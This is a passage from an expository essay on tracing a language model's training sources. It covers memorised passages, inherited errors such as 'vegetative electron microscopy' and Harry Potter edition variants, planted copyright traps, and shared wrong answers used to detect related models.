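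The passage also has to be distinctive. Copyright notices, lists of page numbers and standard legal phrases are easy to complete, so completing them is not evidence that a model saw a particular book. A commission's report contains a lot of this material, such as its terms of reference and appendix headings. A sentence describing how a specific hanger on a bridge failed is better evidence, unless R took it from an engineer's earlier memo.

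Most importantly, nobody else should have quoted the passage. An investigator can search the web and the open corpora for short strings from it, which will also catch many near-copies. The search will miss some quotations because it can't cover private or deleted pages. The investigator can then try the passage on control models that did not train on R, such as Phi-4, and should discard it if any of them can continue it.

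Quotations can even help. Suppose S quotes two sentences of R and then returns to its own summary, and an investigator prompts the model with those two sentences. A model that knows them only from S should continue with S's summary or with something new. If it continues with the next several sentences of R, which no known document quotes, it has probably trained on R or on a copy of that part of it. No published study appears to have tried this systematically, and the method would need testing on models with known training data.

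The strength of such evidence depends mostly on how thorough the search for quotations was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model trained on R reproduces a given unquoted passage with probability 2%. A model trained without R would almost never produce the passage by chance, but perhaps one passage in 1,000 is quoted in places the search missed, often enough for that model to reproduce it. The likelihood ratio for a success is then 0.02/0.001 = 20. A failure has a ratio of 0.98/0.999, or about 0.98, so it barely changes the odds. Successes with several passages from different chapters would be much stronger evidence than one success, because a single overlooked quotation could not explain them all.

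Successes will be rare, however, unless the corpus contained many copies of R. Reciting a passage exactly usually requires much stronger memorization than a membership test does, and in the OLMo 2 experiment even a membership test worked only after four to eight exposures. If R appeared in the corpus only once, the model may have learned from it and still be unable to reproduce any diagnostic sentence.

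## Do models reproduce errors and variants that point to a particular source?

A model might repeat a document's mistakes even if it can't recite its sentences. Reciting a passage exactly takes strong memorisation, but a mistake that points to a particular source may be only three words long. A few such mistakes have turned up in language models by accident, and researchers have planted others.

### A phrase from a bad scan

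Scanning electron microscopy is a standard way to image very small structures, but "vegetative electron microscopy" doesn't exist. In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025) count 22 papers that mention it and trace the phrase to two 1950s papers in *Bacteriological Reviews*, a journal printed in two columns. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reproduces a 1959 page with "vegetative" in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right. Software that reads straight across the page joins them into one phrase.

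Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraudulent papers, suggested this explanation after a Russian chemist pointed out the phrase in 2022. He also suspected that a language model had learned the phrase from the scan and reproduced it in text that a network of Iranian authors then plagiarised.

Snoswell and colleagues gave several models snippets of the 1950s papers to complete. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The 17 most probable completions from a version of GPT-3.5 all contained the phrase. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 reproduced it too. The researchers compared what was known about each model's training data and named Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, as the phrase's most likely route into the models.

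The test leaves little doubt that GPT-3 trained on some text containing the phrase. Most papers containing the phrase came too late to be GPT-3's source, because it became common in papers only in the 2020s. GPT-2 didn't reproduce the phrase, which also helps to date the text, but this is weaker evidence because GPT-2 might have seen the phrase and failed to learn it. GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters and could retain far more rare text.

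It is harder to show that GPT-3 learned the phrase from the bad scan. Two Iranian papers had used the phrase in English captions and abstracts in 2017 and 2019, too early for GPT-3 to have produced it. In Farsi, the words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, so an author or translator could have produced the phrase without ever seeing the scan. A correction by the publisher MDPI fits this explanation, since it changed "vegetative electron microscopy" in one paper to "scanning electron microscopy".

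This looks like a case of independent origin, which weakens the inference considerably. A model could have learned the same three words from the scan or from the Iranian abstracts. The prompts somewhat favour the scan, because a model trained only on the recent abstracts would be less likely to produce the phrase in the middle of a 1950s paper on bacteria. A longer completion would be better evidence. The faulty software probably merged other lines on the page too, so a model that learned from the scan might go on to produce more merged lines, which the Iranian papers don't contain.

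Naming Common Crawl does not narrow down the source much. According to Mozilla's *How Common Crawl Data Infrastructure Shaped the Battle Royale over Generative AI*, the archive supplied more than 80% of GPT-3's training tokens, so almost any obscure phrase that GPT-3 reproduces probably came from there. Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real* notes that the team could make the connection only because OpenAI had disclosed its use of Common Crawl. The researchers did not identify a specific page within the collection, which could include both the scan and the Iranian abstracts.

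When a later model produces the phrase, that is hardly evidence that the model learned it from the scan. Fraud hunters discussed the phrase online from 2022, newspapers reported on it, and more papers repeated it. Its publisher, Elsevier, at first defended it as a short way of saying "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", much as scribes left errors alone when they could find some meaning in them. Elsevier corrected the paper only afterwards. A recent model could have learned the phrase from any of these texts, including the articles that explain why it is wrong.

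Freethink also mentions that Google's AI advised people to put glue on pizza, advice that the news site 404 Media traced to a Reddit post. That case is poor evidence about training, because Google's search summaries draw on pages looked up at the time of answering. An investigator has to switch off web search before treating a repeated mistake as a sign of what a model learned.

### The edition that Llama recites

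Cooper and colleagues got Llama 3.1 70B to reproduce the first Harry Potter novel from a prompt of a few words. They compared the output with the copy in Books3, on which Meta had trained the model. The word-by-word similarity was 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the remaining differences were in formatting and spelling, with American forms such as "Mommy" in the output where the Books3 copy has British ones such as "Mummy". The output also occasionally left out a one-line paragraph.

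One difference in the first chapter affects the story. In the Books3 copy, Hagrid, who has arrived on a borrowed flying motorbike, says he had better get the bike away. In the model's recitation, he says "I'll be takin' Sirius his bike back". Cooper and colleagues found that this line, which had looked like the model's invention, was the wording of editions printed before 2004. The publishers changed it because later books made it implausible that Hagrid would return the bike to Sirius.

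The Lexicon's *Edits and Changes to the Text of PS*, a list on a fan website, reports that the British publisher, Bloomsbury, adopted the change, but that the American publisher, Scholastic, still had not by the summer of 2005. The two publishers' editions also differ in spelling. *Harry Potter and the Transfiguration of Language*, a comparison of the original texts, begins with Bloomsbury's "neighbours" and Scholastic's "neighbors".

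| Text | Spelling | What Hagrid will do with the bike |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomsbury, before the 2004 change | British | return it to Sirius |
| Bloomsbury, after the change | British | get it away |
| Scholastic, until at least summer 2005 | American | return it to Sirius |
| Copy in Books3 | British | get it away |
| Llama's recitation | American | return it to Sirius |

An editor would first rule out the Books3 copy as the only source, because nobody who had only the revised line could guess that Hagrid originally mentioned Sirius. The revision therefore works like a separative error, even though the publishers made it deliberately. The spelling alone would not rule that copy out, since a model trained mostly on American text might change "Mummy" to "Mommy" on its own, much as scribes adapted texts to their own dialect.

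The old line is the original reading, so every early printing has it, and it can't show which of the other editions Llama learned from. The American spelling is more helpful because the Scholastic edition introduced it. A single Scholastic copy, perhaps printed as late as 2005, would explain both features. An early Bloomsbury copy would explain them only if the model had also Americanised the spelling.

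Llama could have learned the old line from a source other than the book, since The Lexicon prints both versions side by side. Isolated quotations are much less likely to explain American spelling throughout a 304-page novel. The evidence therefore favours an American text, but it doesn't prove that the text came in one file, because several partial copies could also explain the spelling.

Llama trained on the Books3 copy, but its recitation has neither that copy's spelling nor its version of Hagrid's line. An investigator who had only the recitation might wrongly conclude that the British text was never in the corpus. This mismatch may be partly due to the method of generation. Cooper and colleagues used beam search, which follows several likely continuations and outputs the most probable one, and it gave the old line in every configuration they tried. Because Llama's weights are open, an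 investigator could calculate the probability of the revised line at the same point. If that probability were much higher than in a model that had not trained on the revision, it would be evidence of the British copy.

The same program reproduced about the first two-thirds of "The Case for Reparations", an essay in the Ta-Nehisi Coates book that Cooper and colleagues also tested. The Books3 copy has "twenty-one" where Llama wrote "21". The essay first appeared in *The Atlantic* in 2014, so the numeral might come from the magazine's text. But anyone copying the essay could have changed the word to a numeral, so this difference means little until someone compares the magazine and book versions at many such places.

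Variants like these could help settle whether models learned books from complete copies. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) found no exact match in two large web corpora for about 61% of the passages it extracted, and 80 of its 81 test books were in Books3 or LibGen. This is circumstantial evidence for complete copies, though a search for exact matches misses quotations with small changes. The evidence would be much stronger if the extracted passages also shared the misprints of a particular pirated file.

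Which edition a model reproduces may not matter to every court. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), Lemley and Cooper predict that judges will treat a model as containing a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract from the model. The American and British texts of a book would count equally under that test, but the difference could matter in a dispute over how the developer obtained the book.

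### Stories with one version and stories with many

The Harry Potter comparison was possible because the novel exists in a few fixed forms, unlike many traditional tales. In *Multilingual in Name Only?*, Adeeba, Khan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.1, Qwen-3-Max and DeepSeek-3.1 to write Urdu stories set in Pakistan from 31 titles. Twelve of the titles belonged to existing works that the researchers used for comparison. GPT-5.4 scored from 0 to 1 how much each new story overlapped with the original in plot, theme, characters and ending.

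All three models reproduced the plot of "The Tortoise and the Hare" completely (a score of 1.00). None reproduced "The Fool Donkey", a fable that circulates in many versions in South Asia and elsewhere. Adeeba and colleagues conclude that models memorise a story with a stable plot, but that when a story's plot varies, no single version dominates the training data.

That is plausible, but two fables can't establish it. "The Tortoise and the Hare" is one of the best-known fables in the world, so the models had probably seen it far more often. The scoring may also have exaggerated the difference, because it compared each story with one original. A model that faithfully retold a different version of "The Fool Donkey" could have received a low score. Everyone tells "The Tortoise and the Hare" in much the same way, so a tale with many versions should be more useful for tracing sources. If a model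 told such a tale with an ending found in only one collection, that would be some evidence of where it learned the tale.

The three English classics in the comparison are relevant to whether a model learned a story from primary or derivative documents. GPT-5.1's version of "The Monkey's Paw" scored 0.90 for theme but only 0.29 for plot. Adeeba and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that a model has learned about a story from summaries and criticism without memorising the story itself. But the prompt asked for a Pakistani setting, so even a model that knew the original well would have had to change the characters and many of the events. Asking the model to retell the original would be a fairer test.

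For five well-known Urdu works, the overlap in plot was close to zero. Given the title of Ismat Chughtai's "The Quilt", a 1942 story in which the quilt stands for hidden desire between women, Qwen wrote a story about an actual quilt and used the word 35 times. The researchers infer that these works were largely absent from the training data. The language of the request may also have contributed, since a model can evidently retell a story in one language and fail to retell it in another. When the same models were given the titles of the English classics, 38.1% of the stories they wrote in English were faithful retellings, compared with 19.4% in Urdu.

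Some of the models' mistakes in Urdu suggest English sources. Urdu has separate words for a brother's son and a sister's son, and the models confused them, as someone translating the English word "nephew" might. One story has a "gas station" where Pakistanis would say "petrol pump". A model that learned mostly from English text might well make these errors, but any such model could make them independently, so we can't use them to identify a particular document.

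A mistranslation found in only one published edition would be more specific evidence of a source. If a model was asked about a scene in English and repeated an error found only in the Turkish edition, the likely source would be that edition or something based on it. Srivastava and colleagues have already aligned passages from novels in ten languages, the kind of material an investigator would need to find such errors.

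### Errors planted on purpose

Mapmakers have long added fictitious streets and towns to their maps, and dictionary publishers have added fake entries, to expose anyone who copied their work. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, tested whether this method works on a language model. They worked with the developers of CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens of English, French and computer code. A model this small memorises little of so much text, and two existing membership tests did barely better than chance on ordinary books from its corpus, with AUCs of 0.51 and 0.52.

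The researchers had Llama 2 generate meaningless or odd sequences of 25, 50 or 100 tokens. They inserted each sequence 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 times at random points in a single public-domain book, and the model was trained on each book twice. They generated a second set of sequences in the same way but kept it out of the training data. Since the two sets otherwise differed only by chance, any consistent difference in how well the model predicted them had to come from training.

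Meeus and colleagues scored each sequence by dividing CroissantLLM's prediction error on it by Llama 2's, which partly corrects for how hard the sequence is to predict. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing planted sequences from unplanted ones.

| Insertions in the book | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
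| 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

Only the longest traps, repeated 1,000 times, reached 0.75. Even then, one trap is weak evidence. If the scores for both sets follow bell curves of equal width, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect a single trap only about a quarter of the time. On the same assumption, combining the scores of seven such traps, each in its own book, would raise the detection rate to about 80%.

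When the researchers instead repeated a genuine 50-token excerpt from a book 100 times, detection was no better than chance, so the traps did not fail because they were out of place in the books. Among the 100-token traps repeated 1,000 times, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable to about 0.8 for the least predictable. Models apparently retain arbitrary text better, which adds to its value as evidence.

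Random planting gives an outsider a known false positive rate, which most membership tests lack. Suppose a publisher generates 1,000 sequences, prints one chosen at random and keeps the other 999 secret. If a model never trained on the printed sequence, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it gives that sequence the most suspicious score. The publisher can calculate this without a second model or any knowledge of the rest of the corpus.

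Repeating a trap a thousand times would ruin most books. Meeus and colleagues think the method is more practical for websites, which can spread a trap over many articles and hide it from readers. They put one in an invisible part of a web page and confirmed that Common Crawl's crawling software collected it. Deduplication is the greater obstacle. Developers usually delete duplicate documents, which leaves the traps in place, but some also delete repeated passages within and between documents, which can remove them. Meeus and colleagues point out that deleting repeated passages takes a lot of computation on a large corpus and may harm a model's performance.

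Research from 2025 suggests how a trap might survive such cleaning. Liu and colleagues got models to learn an original text by fine-tuning them on altered versions, with half the tokens replaced at random. These versions looked like gibberish and contained no long run of the original. A filter that looks for repeated passages would miss them, though one that removes gibberish might catch them. Fine-tuning also exposes a model to the altered text far more intensively than a few web pages would in a corpus of trillions of tokens.

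The same result makes a trap weaker evidence that a model trained on the publisher's page, because someone else could scatter fragments of the trap online and the model might learn it from those. This is less likely if the trap is hidden from readers.

Planted facts are an alternative to planted strings. Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2025) invented events and Gaber and colleagues (2026) invented facts to study how models learn, and their results show that a model can pick up a planted fact and answer questions about it. A false fact also survives rewording, which would destroy a string. Traps may be hard to detect partly because of the comparison model. Meeus and colleagues had only Llama 2, an unrelated model. The 2026 experiment on OLMo 2 had a nearly identical model for comparison, and documents seen only once were slightly easier to detect than the longest and most repeated traps. That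 difference may also reflect OLMo 2's larger size and the use of whole documents as the inserted texts. An outsider testing a commercial model would be in a position closer to that of Meeus and colleagues.

A hidden string of gibberish would identify a model's source more precisely than an invented fact. Suppose the commission had hidden a sentence of gibberish in the online edition of the bridge report, R. No encyclopedia writer would include it in a summary, so a model that had learned the sentence almost certainly trained on R or a full copy of it. A false fact is easier to learn, but it spreads to other sources. If the encyclopedia's publisher had invented a bridge keeper for S, hundreds of websites would now mention him, and a model that named him could have learned of him from any of them. Either trap would have to be online before the model's training began. For documents without a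 trap, an investigator can use only the mistakes that authors and copyists happened to make.

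## Do models' shared wrong answers reveal shared sources?

Mistakes can link two models to each other as well as to a document, much as conjunctive errors link two manuscripts. If two models say that the bridge inquiry made 34 recommendations, both may have trained on encyclopedia article S or its copies, one may have learned from the other, or both may have made the same mistake for reasons unrelated to their sources. Researchers have measured shared mistakes on a large scale, mostly to test whether models are independent enough to check each other's work or whether one developer has reused another's model.

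### Agreement when both models are wrong

Two good models agree on most questions because both are right. Researchers therefore look only at the questions that both models get wrong, and count how often they choose the same wrong answer. A multiple-choice question with k options has k − 1 wrong ones, so two models that picked among them at random would agree with probability 1/(k − 1). That is 1/3 with four options and 1/9 with ten.

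In an early study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) compared the wrong answers of 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a test of more than 12,000 questions, many with ten options. Each pair of models had at least 994 questions that both got wrong, and the median was about 4,600. He expressed each pair's agreement on these questions as a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeded chance. The lowest z-score was 2.97 and the median was 13.15, so chance can't explain the overall pattern. But z-scores grow with the number of questions, so they are a poor measure of the size of the effect.

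Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured the size directly, using the answers collected by two public leaderboards.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Average agreement when both are wrong | 42.3% | 60% |
| Pairs that agree more than chance predicts | 100% | 97.5% |

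Shared origins explain only part of models' agreement on wrong answers. In a regression on the Hugging Face data, coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points to a pair's agreement rate, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. Models of average accuracy that shared neither still agreed about 40% of the time, roughly three times the chance rate. Accurate models agreed more than weak ones, even across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend and finds that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, strengthens it.

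On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Those questions made up about 22% of the test, or roughly 3,100, so the two models differed on about four of them. By comparison, the figure was 97% for two Meta models, one of which appears to add image recognition to a close relative of the other. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the Google and Writer models, but two models trained separately would be unlikely to match so closely. One may be a version of the other, or the leaderboard may have recorded one model's answers under two names. The agreement fits both explanations equally well.

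### Stemma

Few pairs are that clear. Related models are usually hard to pick out because unrelated models also share many mistakes. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) presents a method that takes its name and reasoning from manuscript studies, and so gives little weight to an answer that unrelated models also give. The investigator needs the probabilities that the source model assigns to its answers, but only ordinary text replies from the suspect model.

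The program first finds a question format that gets clear answers from each model. It tries six formats on 100 spare questions and rejects any that lead the model to answer with the same letter more than 70% of the time. It then keeps the remaining format that most often produces a readable choice.

Next, the source model answers 3,000 questions from MMLU, an older test with four options per question. It sees each question four times with the options rotated, so that every option appears once under each letter. The program keeps a question only if the source chooses the same wrong option in at least three of the four rotations and, on average, finds that option at least as probable as the best alternative. A control model, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, must choose that option no more than once in four. The program then ranks the remaining questions by

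score = z(r) − 0.5 · z(b),

where r is the average margin by which the source prefers its wrong answer, b is the share of the control model's answers that match it, and z puts both on a common scale. (The program caps the first term at ±2 so that a few extreme margins can't dominate.) The top 40 questions become the probes.

Finally, the suspect answers the 40 probes in all four rotations. Its score is the share of these 160 answers that match the source's wrong answer. Unreadable replies count as mismatches.

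In one example, the source was Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B. Its instruction-tuned version matched 39 of the source's 40 answers, while Qwen3-1.7B, which the study treats as unrelated, matched 10. On 40 questions chosen at random, the gap was much smaller, at 32 to 21.

Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma on 56 public models in seven groups of eight. Each group contained a base model and versions of it that developers had trained further, compressed or merged with other models. They compared each of 14 source models with the other 55, which gave 770 pairs, 98 of them related. Stemma had an AUC of 0.967 and detected 87.8% of related pairs at a threshold that wrongly flagged no more than 1% of unrelated ones. It did slightly better, with an AUC of 0.995 and 93.5% detection, on 1,260 pairs that included models running with different instructions, different sampling settings or retrieved documents in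 the prompt.

Most of this success came from the choice of questions.

| How the 40 questions were chosen | AUC | Related pairs detected at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.751 | 14.3% |
| At random from those the source got wrong | 0.844 | 43.9% |
| At random from those that passed every filter | 0.948 | 67.4% |
| By rank | 0.967 | 87.8% |

Using only wrong answers tripled the detection rate, which supports the editors' rule that only errors reveal descent. Removing unstable and common errors raised the rate further.

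A positive result is strong evidence that two models are related, but not proof. The test detects 87.8% of related pairs at a 1% false positive rate, so a positive result is about 88 times as likely for a related pair as for an unrelated one. If one suspect in 100 were related to the source, a positive result would raise the probability of a relationship from 1% to about 47%. The 1% false positive rate is based on at most six false positives among 672 unrelated pairs, drawn from only seven groups of models. The study also did not cover developers who try to evade the test, for instance by retraining a model on MMLU questions. Stronger models get fewer of these questions wrong, so testing them would require harder questions.

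A high Stemma score links two models but doesn't show which came first or whether both came from a third, so Stemma doesn't draw a family tree, despite its name.

### Family trees and the order of training

Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, did draw trees, for 111 open and 45 closed models, with a method borrowed from genetics. Each model continues 128 short pieces of mathematical text or code 32 times, and the program compares the first four characters of the continuations. If P₁(a|g) is the share of model 1's continuations of text g that begin with the characters a, the similarity of two models is

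S = Σ P₁(a|g) · P₂(a|g) / √( Σ P₁(a|g)² × Σ P₂(a|g)² ),

where the sums run over all texts and continuations. The distance between the models is −log S, and neighbour joining, which researchers have also tried on manuscripts, turns the distances into a tree.

The program recovered the true family tree of five descendants of the open model Mistral 7B, whose histories were public, when it used mathematical texts. With code, it got the tree's shape right but misplaced the root, a difficulty editors also have with manuscripts. In the larger trees, most models grouped with their own families.

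The exceptions are more relevant to tracing documents. OPT, Pythia and a Falcon model, from three different developers, were mixed in the tree. Yax and colleagues point out that all three were trained on versions of Common Crawl, and suggest that some early GPT-3 models are nearby for the same reason. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by varying the training text. PhyloLM counts every kind of agreement, so two models can be close in the tree because of shared text, shared ancestry or both.

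Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found that separately trained models with similar data can behave more alike than a model and its true descendant. Their test avoids this problem by using the order of the training text. Developers normally shuffle a corpus before training, and a model retains passages from late in training slightly better than those from early on. Potts (2026), in *The archai of palimpsestic memorization*, illustrates why with an experiment on OLMo 2, in which the model's prediction error on an inserted text fell sharply within about 25 training steps of the insertion, then slowly rose again as training continued on other text.

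To test a suspect, a developer takes many passages from the original training run and calculates, for each passage xᵢ,

log [ P_suspect(xᵢ) / P_reference(xᵢ) ].

An unrelated model serves as the reference, to correct for how predictable the passage is. The developer then calculates the rank correlation between these values and the passages' positions in training. Because the order was random, a model that doesn't descend from that training run should show no correlation except by chance, and the developer can calculate the exact probability of a false alarm.

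The correlations are tiny, between about 0.001 and 0.1, but they can be detected reliably with enough passages. The researchers tested more than 40 descendants of Pythia and OLMo models, and for all but six, a correlation that strong would occur by chance at most about once in 100 million times. One Pythia model turned out to have been trained on a different version of the corpus from the one listed in its documentation. The three descendants that the test most clearly failed to detect had also become much worse at predicting ordinary text.

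A model trained on almost the same documents in a different order showed essentially no correlation. Shared text alone therefore can't produce a positive result, though it might with PhyloLM. But the test requires knowing the order of at least part of the training data, which few developers publish.

### Descent of a model and descent of knowledge

Stemma and the training-order test show that one model descends from another, or that both come from the same base model. They don't show which documents either model learned a fact from. Suppose a suspect model shares the source model's wrong answers on the 40 probes, and both also give 34 as the number of recommendations the inquiry made. The suspect probably inherited 34 from the source model, but the source model may have learned it from S, from any copy of S, or from a website whose author swapped the digits independently.

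Evidence of descent is still useful. If ten versions of one base model all answer 34, they should count as one witness, like the forty copies of manuscript D. And if a closed product turns out to be a version of OLMo, anyone can search OLMo's public training data for R and S, although the product's developer may have trained it on other documents later.

Comparing models also adds little when the investigator already has S. If the second model trained separately, its answer of 34 is evidence that it trained on S whether or not the first model gives the same answer. Shared errors are more useful when the source is unknown, because an arbitrary mistake in two unrelated models suggests a common text to look for, but most errors that models share are not arbitrary.

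### Other reasons for shared mistakes

Some apparent shared errors come from mistakes in the answer key. Bradley found 160 questions that all 37 models missed. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same option, and six of the seven had a wrong answer in the key or more than one correct option. This may partly explain why accurate models share more errors. As models improve, faulty questions make up a growing share of those they are marked wrong on, and good models will tend to agree on the true answer.

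Other questions have a tempting wrong option. Bradley gave GPT-4o nine reading-comprehension questions without their passages, 1,200 times each. On three of them, it chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. It often strongly favored one option even when given only the options. In *ADAGE* (2026), a test of analogical reasoning, Arabic options that nearly matched the right theme drew 34.4% of errors, compared with 26.9% for options from unrelated groups.

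The chance rate of 1/(k − 1) ignores such preferences. Suppose a question offers 43, 34, 7 and 120 as the number of recommendations, and that 80% of the models that get it wrong choose 34, while 10% choose each of the others. Two wrong models chosen at random will then agree with probability

0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66,

twice the nominal one in three. On questions like this, unrelated models would exceed the 60% average on HELM.

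Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, use a better baseline. For each pair among 38 models, they estimate from the other 36 how often two wrong answers to the same question match. They then calculate

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

which is zero when a pair shares no more errors than expected. Even after this correction, models that write alike tended to share more errors. The researchers judged likeness by how well a compression program could shorten two models' replies together, allowing for their length and the characters they contained. Greater differences in writing went with fewer shared errors on all ten tests, with an average correlation of −0.22 after adjusting for meaning and ability. The association is modest, and it could come from related parameters,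 similar fine-tuning or similar instructions.

This baseline has a drawback for tracing documents. If nearly all 38 models had trained on copies of S, most would answer 34, and the expected agreement would be high. The correction would remove much of the effect of the shared text as well as the effect of the tempting option.

Models may also make similar errors when they estimate quantities. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, 529 questions about quantities that one can only estimate. Each model answered each question about 350 times, and the researchers measured its average error in powers of ten. Across the 105 pairs of models, these errors had an average correlation of 0.83.

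A few enormous and tiny quantities inflate that figure, and methods less sensitive to them give 0.64 to 0.67. All the models also overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, so their answers shifted towards roughly a million. People show a similar bias towards the middle of a range, so it needn't come from any particular text. But the correlation remained between 0.60 and 0.69 after the researchers removed this trend. Removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the models' average errors by only about 5%, so mistakes in the answer key weren't the main cause either.

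Models from the same family were not detectably more alike in their wrong answers than other models. This is evidence against shared ancestry as the main cause, although 15 models may be too few to detect a modest difference. Kim and colleagues tested far more models and did find such a difference on multiple-choice tests. Fortuna and Bertalanič conclude that they can't tell from their results whether models share wrong answers because they learned from similar text or because of features of the questions themselves.

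The testing procedure can also create patterns in models' errors. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) reports that the strongest pattern across 24 models, apart from overall ability, was a preference for certain answer letters. This pattern stayed with the letters when the options were rotated, and it depended on a single small model. This is a good reason to rotate the options, as Stemma does.

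Distillation, in which one model trains on another's outputs, is harder to rule out. Suppose a teacher model learns 34 from S and writes thousands of practice answers about bridges. A student trained on those answers may also output 34, even if its training data included neither S nor any human-written copy of it. The shared mistake would still trace back to S, but the student would have picked it up only through the teacher. Model-written text on the open web can have the same effect without anyone intending it.

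Stemma's benchmark doesn't measure how often this happens. Its groups include distilled models, but Zhang and colleagues classified them by the parameters they started from, not by their teacher. A version of Mistral trained on reasoning written by a DeepSeek model counts as a relative of Mistral only, whether or not it also picked up the teacher's characteristic mistakes. The training-order study likewise tested models built from another model's parameters, not models trained only on its output.

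### Claims about common text

Fukui (2026), in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, nevertheless attributes the bias behind models' shared errors to their common training text. Fukui asked four models from four companies ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems, and all four were wrong on the same 172 of the 3,000 questions.

With yes-or-no questions, any two models that are wrong necessarily give the same answer, so the evidence lies in whether they fail on the same questions. If two models are wrong on shares p₁ and p₂ of the questions, both are wrong on

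p₁p₂ + ρ · √( p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂) ),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula to separate chance overlap from correlated failure. With error rates of 10% and 5%, chance alone gives 0.5% shared errors, and a correlation of 0.3 raises this to about 2.5%.

They applied it to 15 open models judging whether claims were true, and read each model's judgement from its internal activity. Errors had an average correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only a little higher within families (9.8%) than across them (8.9%), and with another way of reading the judgements it was slightly lower within families. The number of shared errors is therefore a poor guide to ancestry,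 because it also depends heavily on how often each model is wrong.

Fukui's models made similar errors, but 43.6% of the shared errors were on one question, whether a script was used for religion, and most of the shared errors overall were incorrect "yes" answers. Anyone guessing about an obscure ancient script might say yes. The pattern remained when Fukui excluded the religion question, which is some evidence that a single bad guess doesn't explain all of it. But he didn't compare models trained on different corpora, so shared training text is only one possible cause.

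*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions. It lists overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning and similar architecture as possible causes. Part of the correlation may be arithmetic. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0), and the outcome is the same for every model. Suppose half the events happen, and two forecasters give probabilities unrelated to the outcomes or to each other, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Their errors will still have a correlation of

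0.25 / (0.25 + 0.25²) = 0.8,

where the first 0.25 is the variance of the outcomes. Real forecasts are not random, so this doesn't explain the result away, but a correlation of 0.8 isn't by itself a sign of shared knowledge.

### An experiment that could isolate common text

To show that shared training text causes shared errors, researchers would have to vary how much text the models share and keep the other causes fixed. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes splitting a dataset into two training sets with a chosen amount of overlap, but it compares the resulting models' internal representations rather than their errors.

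To test whether shared mistakes reveal shared sources, researchers could invent 400 facts about fictitious bridges and write a true and a false version of each. They would train two models, A and B, from scratch, without using any text written by other models. For each fact, one coin toss would decide whether A's corpus contained the true or the false version, and another would decide for B. This would give about 100 facts in each of the four combinations.

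Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a model repeats the mistake with probability 0.7 if it trained on the false version and 0.1 otherwise.

| False version in | Both models give the planted wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Both corpora | 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% |
| One corpus | 0.7 × 0.1 = 7% |
| Neither corpus | 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% |

Since coin tosses assign the facts to rows, tempting and badly worded questions should be about equally common in each row. The models' shared habits would also affect every row, and neither model could have learned a mistake from the other, so the difference between the rows would measure the effect of the text. A third model, trained on A's answers but on neither set of documents, would show how many of the planted mistakes distillation passes on.

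Planting mistakes in training data need not be prohibitively expensive. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) inserted several experiments into a single training run of an OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters. The resulting model answered 55.15% of 10,000 benchmark questions correctly, compared with 55.51% for the original. Planted mistakes would still be an idealised case, because researchers would choose how often each one appeared.

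A study that takes fewer resources could use existing open models with searchable training corpora. Researchers would collect the wrong answers that two unrelated models share, search both corpora for each one, and check whether the models agree more often when the mistake appears in both. They would have to compare mistakes that are equally easy to make, because a mistake that people often make will appear in more documents, and a model could also easily make it without having seen it.

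## Can data attribution name the documents behind an answer?

When the training corpus is open, an investigator can look for the source of an answer directly instead of inferring it from the model's mistakes. Data attribution methods rank the training documents for a given answer. Some search the corpus for text that matches or states the answer, which provides evidence of entailment. Others use the model's gradients to estimate each document's influence, meaning how much it raised the answer's probability. The two approaches often pick different documents.

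### Searching the text

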